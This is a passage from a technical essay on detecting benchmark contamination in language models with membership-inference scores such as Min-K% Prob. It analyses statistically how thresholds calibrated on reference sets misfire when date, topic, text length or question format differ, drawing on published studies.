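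Edwards and colleagues point out that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the error rates are incompatible with the observed rate of positives, which can happen when validation data don't transfer to the study sample. But many shifts produce estimates that look plausible, as the table shows.

| Difference from reference scores | True share leaked | Flag rate | Corrected with the reference's rates |
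|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 0.2 higher | 0% | 7.4% | 32% |
| 0.5 higher | 0% | 12.6% | 100% |
| 1 higher | 0% | 26% | 275% |
| 1 higher | 10% | 27.8% | 299% |
| 1 lower | 10% | 0.5% | −59% |
| 1 lower | 100% | 1.6% | −45% |

A shift of only 0.2 in a completely clean benchmark produces a contamination estimate of 32%, which would look like an ordinary audit finding. A shift of 0.5 makes a clean benchmark look fully leaked, because members in the reference also score 0.5 higher than non-members. The shifted clean benchmark and a fully leaked benchmark without the shift have identical score distributions, so no other threshold or formula could separate them without outside information about how the target's clean items score.

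Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it uses the correction to estimate how many pairs drawn from different reviewers of a paper are similar. This can be sensible, because a small negative value can easily arise by chance when the true share is near zero. It would be dangerous in a contamination audit with a transferred threshold, because a fully leaked benchmark whose scores are 1 lower than the reference would get an estimate of −45%, and the auditor would report it as 0% contaminated.

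The correction also magnifies small errors when the detector is weak. Here TPR − FPR is 7.6 points, so for a nearly clean benchmark, each point of error in the FPR becomes about 13 points in the estimate. Sampling error from 394 clean texts alone would give the corrected share a standard error of about 14 points.

Shihab and colleagues developed a related but more cautious method that gives a lower bound on the leaked share and makes almost no assumptions about the scores. It still requires matched clean and seen items. In six tests with 512 audited items each, the bound was zero every time. They estimate that certifying a share of 10–20% would take about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group.

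Machine-learning researchers call the Rogan–Gladen formula adjusted count, or adjusted classify and count. According to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016), practitioners have used it since at least the 1960s, and it is valid only under "prior probability shift", where the shares of the two classes may differ between datasets but the distribution within each class stays the same. In a contamination audit, members' scores must therefore follow the same distribution in the reference and the target, and so must clean items' scores.

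Other estimators don't avoid the problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) compared several methods for estimating the share of items in a class and found that all of them became less accurate as the relationship between the data and the classes changed, overestimating or underestimating the share depending on the direction of the change.

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests comparing the corrected shares from different classifiers. They should agree if the assumption holds, so a large disagreement suggests a problem. An auditor can try this with two thresholds on the same scores. For the target with 10% leaked and scores 1 higher, the corrected share is 299% with the 5% threshold and 229% with a 20% threshold, a clear disagreement. But for the clean target with scores 0.2 higher, the two estimates are 32% and 36%. Sampling error could easily explain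 that difference, so the check would probably miss the shift.

### Deleting the flagged items

Instead of reporting a contamination rate, an evaluator can delete the flagged items and score the model on the rest. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, work out what score to expect. Let $s_0$ be the model's accuracy on clean items and $s_1$ its accuracy on leaked ones. A clean item survives with probability 1 − FPR and a leaked one with probability 1 − TPR, so

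$$\text{filtered score}\approx\frac{(1-a)(1-\text{FPR})\,s_0+a(1-\text{TPR})\,s_1}{(1-a)(1-\text{FPR})+a(1-\text{TPR})}$$

Chai and colleagues measured the error rates on a model they had contaminated by fine-tuning it on MMLU questions. At a false positive rate of 10%, Min-K% Prob missed about 14% of the leaked items. It performed far better here than on WikiMIA, probably because the fine-tuning was so intense. The table combines these rates with the accuracies from their simulations, 50% on clean items and 90% on leaked ones.

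| Share leaked | Score before filtering | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 50.7% |
| 50% | 70% | 55.4% |
| 80% | 82% | 65.3% |

Filtering removes most of the inflation when a tenth of the benchmark leaked, but much less when most of it did. Chai and colleagues conclude that filtering is inadequate under moderate or heavy contamination, and propose altering the model's internal representation of each question instead. For a benchmark with few leaks and a detector this good, the equation gives a more favorable result for filtering than their conclusion does.

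These rates also require a threshold that suits MMLU. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a transferred threshold that is one standard deviation too high makes the detector miss 47% of the leaked items instead of 14%. With half the benchmark leaked, this raises the filtered score from 55% to 63%.

Even a perfect filter would recover only $s_0$, the contaminated model's accuracy on clean items, which may be inflated. Chai and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on leaked MMLU questions three times each, and it scored 66.9% on MMLU questions it had not trained on, compared with 54.9% for a version without the leak. The model may have learned the benchmark's format or subject matter, and deleting the leaked items can't remove the effect of that learning on its score.

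With the weaker detector from the running example, filtering achieves little even without a shift. If 100 of 1,000 questions leaked, filtering at the reference threshold removes about 58 questions, 45 of them clean, and lowers the benchmark score from 54% to 53.7%. If all detector scores are 1 higher, it removes about 278 questions, 234 of them clean, and leaves 56 leaked ones. The benchmark score is then 53.1%, slightly closer to the correct 50%, but the evaluator has lost about a quarter of the clean questions.

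These calculations assume that the deleted clean questions are as hard as the ones that remain. Chai and colleagues warn that they may not be, especially when the FPR is high. Min-K% Prob flags questions with predictable wording, and a model may find these easier than average. Suppose a model answers 50% of a fully clean benchmark correctly, but 70% of the questions that the threshold flags. At an FPR of 5%, deleting the flagged questions lowers its score to 48.9%. At the shifted target's FPR of 26%, the score falls to 43%. An evaluator could easily mistake this seven-point drop for evidence that the deleted questions had leaked.

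## Differences in date and topic between reference and benchmark

WikiMIA's members are older Wikipedia pages about events, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. The newer pages would be harder for a model released before 2023 to predict, even if it had trained on neither group, because they mention people and developments that its training data hardly covered. A threshold between the two groups therefore partly separates old text from new.

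Min-K% Prob is especially prone to this problem because it averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens. In a page about a recent event, these tokens are often names and dates specific to that event. But in a question about the French Revolution or the boiling point of ethanol, even the rarest words appeared in many documents before the model's training ended. Such a question can score like one of WikiMIA's members even if the model was not trained on it.

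### Classifiers that never query the model

If WikiMIA's two groups differed only in membership, nobody could tell them apart without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested this on WikiMIA and seven other datasets used to evaluate membership detection, in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. On all eight, a simple method that used only the data beat the best published detector.

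For WikiMIA, their crudest method extracts every date in a snippet and guesses "member" if all of them fall before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for Min-K%++, the best published method at the time. A classifier they trained on word counts from 80% of the snippets caught 94.7% of the members in the rest.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *SoK*, a review of such datasets. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.988 on WikiMIA's 32-token excerpts and 0.994 on the 128-token ones. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

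The reference set for Shi and colleagues' audit of copyrighted books has the same weakness. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.88 on it, but Das and colleagues reached 0.914 using word counts alone, and 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test portions. Meeus and colleagues found that the distinguishing words included "upon" and fragments of contractions such as "didn" and "wasn". This supports the earlier suspicion that the audit's threshold partly separates older prose from newer prose.

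Choosing members and non-members from nearby dates greatly reduces the differences between them, but some can remain. One of the eight datasets compares papers posted to the preprint site arXiv in February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a computer-vision conference that had its submission deadline in March. Still, the text-only method identified only 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

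These results show that the two groups are easy to separate, but not that Min-K% Prob relies on the same clues as a word counter. Its scores might reflect membership even if the word counter is picking up dates. To check, researchers needed old text that the model had not been trained on.

### Scores for old text that the model never saw

In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text from the held-out portion of the Pile, which the Pythia models did not train on. Neither group then contained anything from the training data, so a membership detector should have had an AUC of 0.5. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of about 0.7, close to its result on the original WikiMIA. Maini and colleagues conclude that such scores track whether a model has learned about a concept, rather than whether it has seen a particular sentence.

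Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how a difference in date affects a threshold. They used Wikipedia articles created between August 2023 and January 2024 as the reference and set thresholds at fixed false positive rates for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Then they applied the thresholds to held-out Wikipedia text from the Pile, which dates from before March 2020. They did the same with arXiv papers. The table shows the share of clean held-out text that Min-K% Prob flagged.

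| Reference for the threshold | FPR set at 1% | FPR set at 5% | FPR set at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, August 2023 to January 2024 | 10.3% | 24.3% | 35.0% |
| arXiv, August 2020 | 4.5% | 13.5% | 24.6% |
| arXiv, January 2022 | 5.3% | 14.6% | 28.7% |
| arXiv, June 2023 | 5.5% | 19.1% | 27.8% |

With the Wikipedia reference, an auditor aiming for a 5% false positive rate would report that 24% of a clean set had leaked. This is close to the 26% in the previous section's invented example, where all the target's scores were one standard deviation higher than the reference's. Duan and colleagues also point out that an article created in 2023 isn't necessarily about something recent. WikiMIA's non-members all describe recent events, so its date effect could well be larger.

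The arXiv errors are smaller, but they appear as soon as the reference papers postdate the Pile's July 2020 cutoff. The Pile's papers go back many years, so a paper from August 2020 is newer than most of them. Duan and colleagues also downloaded the new papers in a different way from the Pile's creators. Either difference could have contributed to the errors, so a reference is not safe just because it dates from shortly after a model's cutoff.

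In the same experiments, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.719 when the non-members were new Wikipedia articles and 0.517 when they were old ones. If the scores in all three groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, members score on average 0.82 standard deviations above new articles but only 0.06 above old unseen ones. The most accurate threshold for separating members from new articles would then flag 34% of the new articles, 66% of the members and 64% of the old unseen articles. An auditor who used this threshold on an old benchmark would get nearly the same flag rate whether or not the benchmark had leaked.

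### LiveBench as the reference

LiveBench's questions are newer than those in most benchmarks an auditor would check. On its own, this would lower LiveBench's scores, make the threshold too low and cause false positives, as with WikiMIA. But LiveBench also contains different kinds of text from most of those benchmarks, which can raise its scores by more than the date difference lowers them.

A threshold calibrated on LiveBench is probably too high for prose, so an audit that used it there would miss leaks. Most of the models that Sun and colleagues tested scored higher on LiveBench than on WikiMIA, even though WikiMIA includes old pages, and they would presumably score lower still on clean prose.

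The error seems to run the same way for school mathematics. All the models in that comparison averaged lower on GSM8K than on LiveBench. Any leaked GSM8K questions would have raised its average, so the gap for clean questions is, if anything, larger. The direction of the error is harder to predict for a benchmark of exercises generated from templates. Duan and colleagues found that held-out texts from DM Mathematics, a set of generated exercises, shared on average 72.8% of their seven-word runs with the Pile's training portion, compared with 32.5% for Wikipedia. Familiar wording would raise the scores of clean exercises and cause false positives. However, the least likely tokens in such exercises are often the numbers, which a model can't easily predict from the template.

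Code had an even higher overlap, at 76.9%, which Duan and colleagues attribute partly to repeated copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags. Uncontaminated code may therefore score higher than LiveBench's mixture of tasks, and a threshold calibrated on all of LiveBench would then produce false positives. I infer this from the overlap rather than from a measured error rate, and a benchmark of short, unusual functions might score differently.

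An auditor could match topics by using only LiveBench's coding questions for a coding benchmark, or only its maths questions for a maths benchmark. The main remaining difference would then be age, and the error would more likely be towards false positives. The sample would also be much smaller. The 2024 version has about 56 questions per task, so a 5% false positive rate on one task would depend on about three questions.

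### Members and non-members from the same source

Most of the apparent success of Min-K% Prob disappears when members and non-members come from the same source and period. Duan and colleagues drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven parts of the Pile and cut each text to at most 200 words. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Min-K% Prob had an AUC between 0.495 and 0.533 on six of the parts and 0.683 on the seventh, code from GitHub.

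Their results also suggest that Min-K% Prob had looked better than simpler scores almost entirely because of the difference in date between members and non-members. On Wikipedia with newer non-members, it had an AUC of 0.719, compared with 0.680 for the average log-probability of all tokens. With non-members from the same period as the members, the two were practically equal, at 0.517 and 0.516.

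Maini and colleagues likewise found an AUC of about 0.5 on Wikipedia text from the same period. On the Pile's arXiv and OpenWebText2 sections, the AUC was near 0.4, so held-out texts tended to score higher than members. The AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile, so a single result of 0.4 is weak evidence. They also found that different scores worked on different kinds of text and none worked on all of them.

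The high AUC on GitHub is explained by how the held-out files were filtered rather than by successful detection. Duan and colleagues released their datasets as MIMIR, a benchmark for membership detection. To build it, they removed held-out texts that shared more than 80% of their 13-word runs with the training data. Because so much code is repetitive, the few files that survived this filter were often unusual. A stricter version of MIMIR removes every held-out text that shares more than 20% of its seven-word runs with the training data.

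Meeus and colleagues ran their word-count classifier on both versions. The table compares its AUC with the AUC that Duan and colleagues reported for Min-K% Prob on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Source | Words only, moderate filter | Min-K% Prob, moderate filter | Words only, strict filter | Min-K% Prob, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.580 | 0.644 |
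| General web | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.539 | 0.578 |
| PubMed Central | 0.508 | 0.512 | 0.783 | 0.792 |
| arXiv | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.730 | 0.734 |
| GitHub | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.860 | 0.890 |

Min-K% Prob did well only where a word counter also did well. Without the filter, the word counter's AUC on GitHub was 0.507, so the filter had created the difference between the two groups.

Removing anything that resembles the training data seems a natural way for auditors to clean a reference. Shihab and colleagues' standard for clean material, for example, includes removing near-duplicates. If the filter is too strict, the remaining texts are unusually unfamiliar and score low, so the resulting threshold flags ordinary clean questions.

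Wang and colleagues explain why even moderate filtering isn't quite sound. If two near-identical rare documents both fall in the training portion of a corpus, deduplication removes one, but if both fall in the held-out portion, both survive, because the filter compares held-out texts only with training texts. The safe approach is to deduplicate the whole corpus before splitting it, which an outsider can't do once the model exists.

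Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, CheckMIABench, splits a shuffled stream of training text into two groups, before and after one point in training. It avoids the problem because Pythia's developers removed duplicates before the shuffle. Wang and colleagues split the stream at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, and tested the copy of the model saved at that step. Classifiers that used only the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected if the groups match.

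Min-K% Prob's AUC on this benchmark was also about 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 0.6% and 1.2% of members, which is no better than flagging texts at random. The standard error of each AUC is about 0.013, so a true value of 0.52 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The largest Pythia model in these tests had 2.8 billion parameters, and bigger models may memorise more. Building this kind of test also requires public training data, saved copies of the model and the exact training order. The developers of Llama and Qwen don't release these, so an auditor can't build one for their models.

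### Separating the text's evidence from the model's

Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, describe the problem with an equation. Let $x$ be a text, $\theta$ the trained model, and $\pi(x)$ the probability that the text is a member judging by its content alone. The logarithm of the odds that the text is a member is then a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{member}\mid x,\theta)}{P(\text{non-member}\mid x,\theta)}=\log\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}+\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x,\text{member})}{p(\theta\mid x,\text{non-member})}$$

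The first term on the right is the evidence from the text, which anyone could use without the model. The second is the evidence from the model, which is what a contamination audit needs. Cebere and colleagues give the example of a set whose members are books from before 2020 and whose non-members are books from after 2023. If a model revealed nothing about its training data, the second term would be zero, but someone could still guess membership much better than chance from the text alone.

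Suppose the dates in a WikiMIA page imply a 95% chance that it belongs to the old group, or odds of 19 to 1, and evidence from the model multiplies those odds by 1.2. The combined odds are 22.8 to 1, or 96%. On a benchmark where every item is old, dates don't help to tell leaked items from clean ones. If half of that benchmark leaked, the same evidence from the model would give odds of only 1.2 to 1, or 55%. A threshold calibrated on WikiMIA would therefore be based mostly on date evidence, which is useless on the target benchmark.

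A Min-K% score combines both kinds of evidence in one number, so an auditor can't subtract the first term from it. Cebere and colleagues instead discard some of the detector's correct guesses at random, depending on how easy each guess would have been from the text alone. A correct guess about a text with $\pi(x)=0.5$ always counts, but in one version of the method, a correct guess about a text with $\pi(x)=0.95$ counts only one time in 19.

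They tested this correction on a small GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with machine-written text as non-members. Text-only classifiers could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. The audit estimates a lower bound on $\mu$, where a $\mu$ of 1 means that membership is as easy to detect as the difference between two normal distributions one standard deviation apart. After 37 passes through the training data, the uncorrected bound was 0.725 and the corrected bound was between 0.172 and 0.211. After 150 passes, the uncorrected bound was 1.856 and the corrected bound was between 0.670 and 0.758. The correction therefore removed a lot of false evidence, but the corrected bound still rose as the model memorised more.

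The correction cannot provide usable evidence when the text alone separates members from non-members. Cebere and colleagues compared Enron emails, which are in the Pile, with emails from a spam collection. Text-only classifiers had AUCs of about 0.98, and the corrected minimum fell to zero. Since word counts separate WikiMIA's two groups with an AUC of about 0.99, the same method would probably find no usable evidence there either. Even where the method works, it measures how much a model reveals about known members and non-members, and does not supply a threshold for a benchmark of unknown status.

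### Newer scores on matched data

Defenders of these methods can reply that chance-level results for Min-K% Prob don't condemn every score. *Gap-K%* compares each token with the token that the model considered most likely at that position, averages the differences over neighbouring tokens, and then uses the lowest k% of these averages. The paper reports these AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model:

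| Dataset | Min-K% Prob | Min-K%++ | Gap-K% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, length 128 | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| MIMIR, Wikipedia | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.586 |
| MIMIR, PubMed Central | 0.523 | 0.540 | 0.543 |
| MIMIR, general web | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.520 |
| MIMIR, GitHub | 0.722 | 0.738 | 0.741 |

The GitHub results are suspect for the reason given above, but the groups in the Wikipedia set seem well matched, so the AUC of 0.586 there is probably a real but weak sign of membership. Model size also helps, as Min-K%++ rose from 0.492 on the smallest Pythia model in the comparison to 0.579 on the largest.

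Repetition also makes members easier to detect. When Duan and colleagues tested models that had trained on the same data between one and 14 times, the AUC increased roughly in line with the number of passes. Popular benchmark questions appear on many websites, so they may be easier to detect than an ordinary web page. More powerful methods train many comparison models. According to Wang and colleagues, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* showed that these methods can succeed on pre-training data, though few auditors could afford them.

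This reply is right that models retain some detectable evidence of membership, which is a reason to keep improving the scores, but it is much weaker support for transferring thresholds. If member and non-member scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, an AUC of 0.586 means that members score about 0.31 standard deviations higher, so a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch 9% of members. In the Wikipedia experiment above, the difference in date moved clean Min-K% scores by about 0.95 standard deviations, three times as much. A newer score would have to be much less sensitive to date, as well as more sensitive to membership, for its threshold to transfer.

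Some scores try to achieve this by adjusting for how predictable a text is. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* addresses the problem that a threshold on likelihood alone can flag predictable text that the model never saw. Its score accounts for the model's uncertainty at each position, so an easy token counts less as evidence of training than one that the model predicted well despite many plausible alternatives. The paper reports gains of up to 3.5 percentage points in average AUC. However, its test sets include WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, a set of Stack Exchange posts. Meeus and colleagues could also tell StackMIAsub's two groups apart by word counts, with an AUC of 0.612.

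A better test would set the threshold on new text and apply it to old unseen text. Duan and colleagues did this for an older adjusted score, which divides the model's loss by the text's compressed size. With a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on the newer Wikipedia articles, this score flagged 17.6% of the old unseen ones. That is lower than the 24.3% for Min-K% Prob, but still more than three times the intended rate.

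## Differences in text length and question format

A reference dataset that matches the benchmark in period and topic can still give the wrong threshold if its texts are longer or shorter than the benchmark's questions. With k = 20, Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of the 25 least likely tokens in a 128-token text, but of only 6 in a 32-token text. A few unusual tokens can move an average of 6 values much further than an average of 25. Scores therefore vary more among short texts, and more of the clean ones exceed a high threshold by chance.

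### Length and the spread of scores

Suppose that the selected tokens in clean texts have log-probabilities with the same mean at every length and a standard deviation of 2, and that they vary independently. The standard deviation of a score is then 2 divided by the square root of the number of selected tokens:

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{6}}\approx0.82\ \text{ at 32 tokens},\qquad \frac{2}{\sqrt{25}}=0.40\ \text{ at 128 tokens}$$

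If the scores are normally distributed, an auditor who wants a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% at 128 tokens sets the threshold 1.645 × 0.40 = 0.66 above the clean mean. For 32-token texts, 0.66 is 0.81 standard deviations, so the threshold flags 21% of the clean ones. A threshold set for the same FPR at 32 tokens is 1.34 above the clean mean, which is 3.4 standard deviations for 128-token texts, so it flags about 0.04% of the clean ones. The table gives the FPR for more combinations.

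| Threshold set at | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 5% | 1% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
| 64 tokens | 12% | 5% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 128 tokens | 21% | 13% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 256 tokens | 29% | 21% | 12% | 5% |

A threshold with a very low FPR also misses more leaks. If training raises the average score by 0.5, a threshold calibrated on 128-token texts detects 35% of 128-token members, while one calibrated on 32-token texts detects fewer than 2%.

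Treating the selected tokens as independent is a simplification. They are chosen because they are the least probable in their text, and a text on an obscure subject tends to have many improbable tokens. These differences between texts don't average out as the texts get longer. If they add a standard deviation of 1 to the scores at both lengths, the threshold set at 128 tokens flags 8.5% of clean 32-token texts, and the one set at 32 tokens flags 2.4% of clean 128-token texts. Length then matters less than it would if the tokens were independent, but neither rate is close to 5%.

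In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the scatter comes from individual tokens. They repeated one stage of OLMo 2's training with thousands of added documents, each chosen at random from a matched pair, and compared the resulting model with the released one. Variation between tokens accounted for 45% of the variance in the score difference between paired documents for short Wikipedia and Stack Exchange texts, but only 9% for arXiv papers. Their score compares two models, so these percentages don't apply directly to Min-K% Prob, but they suggest that the simple calculation is a better guide for short questions than for long documents.

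### Early tokens are harder to predict

Length also changes the average score, because a model has little context for the first tokens of a text. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PDR*, measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions at each position in several kinds of text. Entropy started high and then dropped sharply. The decline was fairly smooth on Wikipedia and GitHub but erratic on arXiv papers and Hacker News forum posts, which mix prose with equations, code or quotations.

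The first ten tokens make up 31% of a 32-token text and 8% of a 128-token text. They can supply all six tokens in the short text's score, but at most ten of the 25 in the long text's. Clean short texts should therefore score lower on average, which counteracts the effect of the wider scatter in their scores.

In the worked example, if clean 32-token texts score 0.3 lower on average than 128-token texts, the threshold set at 128 tokens flags 12% of them instead of 21%. If they score 1 lower, it flags only 2%, but a threshold set at 32 tokens would then flag 20% of clean 128-token texts. An auditor can't tell from length alone whether a transferred threshold is too high or too low.

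Liu and colleagues use this pattern to improve detection. They argue that a confident prediction early in a text is stronger evidence of memorisation, because later tokens are easy to predict from context anyway. Their method selects the lowest 20% of tokens as usual, then multiplies each one's log-probability by a weight that declines with its position. In the linear version, the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens has the weight

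$$w(t)=1-\alpha\,\frac{t-1}{T-1}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the weight falls from 1 at the first token to 0 at the last. Across five models on WikiMIA, the method raised the average AUC of Min-K% Prob by 0.009 at length 64 but lowered it by 0.009 at length 128. It raised the average AUC of Min-K%++ by 0.007 to 0.023 at every length tested.

These weights do not make scores comparable across lengths. Liu and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 1 for lengths 64 and 128 but preferred values such as 0.1 or 0.5 for length 32. If the selected tokens are spread evenly through the text, their average weight is $1-\alpha/2$. A text with an unweighted score of −8 would then score about −4 with an $\alpha$ of 1 and −7.6 with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, so each value of $\alpha$ needs its own threshold.

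It's also unclear how concentrated evidence of membership is in early tokens. A Wikipedia page about an event usually opens with what happened and when, so part of the gap between members and non-members in WikiMIA's early tokens may come from their different dates. On matched arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.587 from the first 16 tokens and 0.726 from the first 4,096. Later tokens therefore added useful evidence, although text beyond 4,096 tokens added almost nothing.

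### Benchmarks with questions of mixed lengths

WikiMIA's separate results for each text length are AUCs, which don't supply a threshold. They may also barely change with length. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Min-K%++ averaged 0.732, 0.739 and 0.736 at lengths 32, 64 and 128.

An auditor could calculate a separate threshold from WikiMIA's texts at each length, but a benchmark has questions of many lengths between those. WikiMIA's short texts are also fragments, because Shi and colleagues made them by truncating longer pages, whereas a benchmark question of the same length is complete and may end in a predictable phrase.

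A single threshold calibrated on texts of mixed lengths can have a different FPR for each length. Suppose half the reference texts have 32 tokens and half have 128, as in the first worked example. A threshold 1.07 above the clean mean gives an overall FPR of 5%, but the rate is 9.6% for the short texts and 0.4% for the long ones. About 96% of the false positives are therefore short texts. If the auditor applies this threshold to a benchmark in which 90% of the questions are short, the FPR rises to 8.7%, even if the questions have the same score distribution as reference texts of the same length.

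Duan and colleagues limited the effect of length by choosing documents of more than 100 words and cutting them to at most 200. This makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but the resulting error rates are weak evidence of how often detectors would err on a benchmark of one-sentence questions.

### Min-K%++ and compression

*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) says that Min-K%++ fixes the dependence on length and the instability on short texts. The method's adjustment at each position should penalise an early token less for being hard to predict, which is some reason to expect an improvement.

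However, Min-K%++ still averages the lowest 20% of tokens. In the simple model above, a threshold set for a 5% FPR on the reference has this FPR on the target:

$$\text{FPR}=1-\Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{reference}}}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens averaged and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The standard deviation of the individual tokens cancels out, so rescaling them leaves every entry in the earlier table unchanged. Averaging all the tokens wouldn't help much either, because a 128-token text would still contribute four times as many tokens as a 32-token text.

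The results also give no reason to expect Min-K%++ to be independent of length. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* found a stronger average correlation between length and AUC for Min-K%++ (0.56) than for Min-K% Prob (0.29). Min-K%++ did have a higher AUC than Min-K% Prob on Banaei and colleagues' matched documents (0.559 against 0.527). But a simpler score, which subtracts the expected log-probability at each position and averages over all tokens, reached 0.566, so the gain seems to come from that adjustment rather than from selecting the lowest-scoring tokens.

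The compression-based score from the previous section, which divides the model's loss by the text's compressed size, also depends on length. A lower score means a more familiar text. *Win-k* (Arkhmammadova et al., 2025) measures the compressed size in bytes, using zlib. The effect of length depends on whether the loss is an average per token or a total. Suppose a model has an average loss of 3 per token on two clean texts, one of 32 tokens that compresses to 120 bytes and one of 128 tokens that compresses to 340 bytes. With the average loss, the longer text scores lower (about 0.009, compared with 0.025), but with the total loss it scores higher (about 1.13, compared with 0.80).

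| Loss used | 32-token text | 128-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Average per token | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.13 |

With the average loss, the long text looks much more familiar only because it takes up more bytes. Using the total loss removes most of this effect, but the short text then looks somewhat more familiar because short texts contain fewer repetitions and compress less well. With either version, scores still vary more for short texts than for long ones.

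A more direct remedy is to subtract the clean mean for each length and divide by the standard deviation expected at that length. In the worked example, this would give the same FPR at every length. However, the auditor must know the clean mean for the benchmark under audit.

Banaei and colleagues similarly divided each document's score by its estimated standard error. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of members detected from 3.8% to 8.8%. But the clean documents' scores averaged 3.2 instead of zero, because training on the inserted documents had also made similar documents more predictable. A cutoff of 2.33, which would flag 1% of clean documents if their scores followed a standard normal distribution, flagged 48% of them.

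Dividing by the standard error also favoured long documents. If the clean average isn't zero, a document with four times as many tokens gets about twice the standardised score, because its standard error is half as large. Of the 427 members that the method detected at a 1% false positive rate, 399 were arXiv papers.

### Evidence from completion tests

Length also affects contamination tests that score the text a model writes instead of the probabilities it assigns. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) asked models to continue the first half of a text and measured the word overlap between the continuation and the original second half. The gap between the overlap scores of leaked and unleaked texts widened as text length rose from 32 to 256.

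*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measures how often a completion test gives false positives. The test shows a model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a maths problem's words and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the problem. It flags the problem if the continuation matches exactly or, in a looser version, if the ROUGE-L score is at least 0.75. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

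Anand tested seven models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table groups the problems by the number of words left to complete after models saw the first 60%, and shows the share of each group that the looser test flagged.

| Model | 8 or fewer | 9–14 | 15–24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
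| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

The last column covers only 55 problems, so its 5.5% is three problems, but the decline appears in all seven models. Problems with at most eight words left accounted for 49% to 73% of each model's flags. On MinervaMath, an older set of problems with about twice as many words left, the same test flagged 0.4% to 3.3% of problems. That difference could reflect less contamination, the longer remaining text, or both.

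MATH-500 alone can't show which flags are false, because models may have trained on it. Anand therefore added 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American maths competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, but the 2025 problems are newer than only four.

With 60% of each problem shown, the looser test flagged 2.1% of the AIME problems on average across the models, and up to 6.7% for a single model. Exact matching flagged none with 40% or 60% shown. With 80% shown, the looser test flagged 13.1% and exact matching flagged 8.6%, or 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which can be all that remains after the first 80%, and a model can complete it correctly without having trained on the problem.

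Stock phrases shared by many problems explained only 21% of the flags on MATH-500, though Anand had expected at least 30%. More often, the beginning of a problem determined an ending specific to that problem, for example when the last words repeated a quantity already defined. Removing common phrases from a benchmark would therefore leave most of these false positives.

Comparing models from different families worked better. Anand called a flag specific to a model if that model's ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75 and the median for models from other families was below 0.5. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given 40%, 60% and 80% of each problem, the share of problems flagged rose from 13.0% to 22.6% to 35.8%, but the share with specific flags rose only from 9.8% to 11.4% to 12.0%. The share with specific flags was between 3.6% and 6.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and at most 3.4% for the other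 five models. This is good evidence that the Qwen2.5 models recall some of MATH-500, though the comparison would miss problems that every family had memorised.

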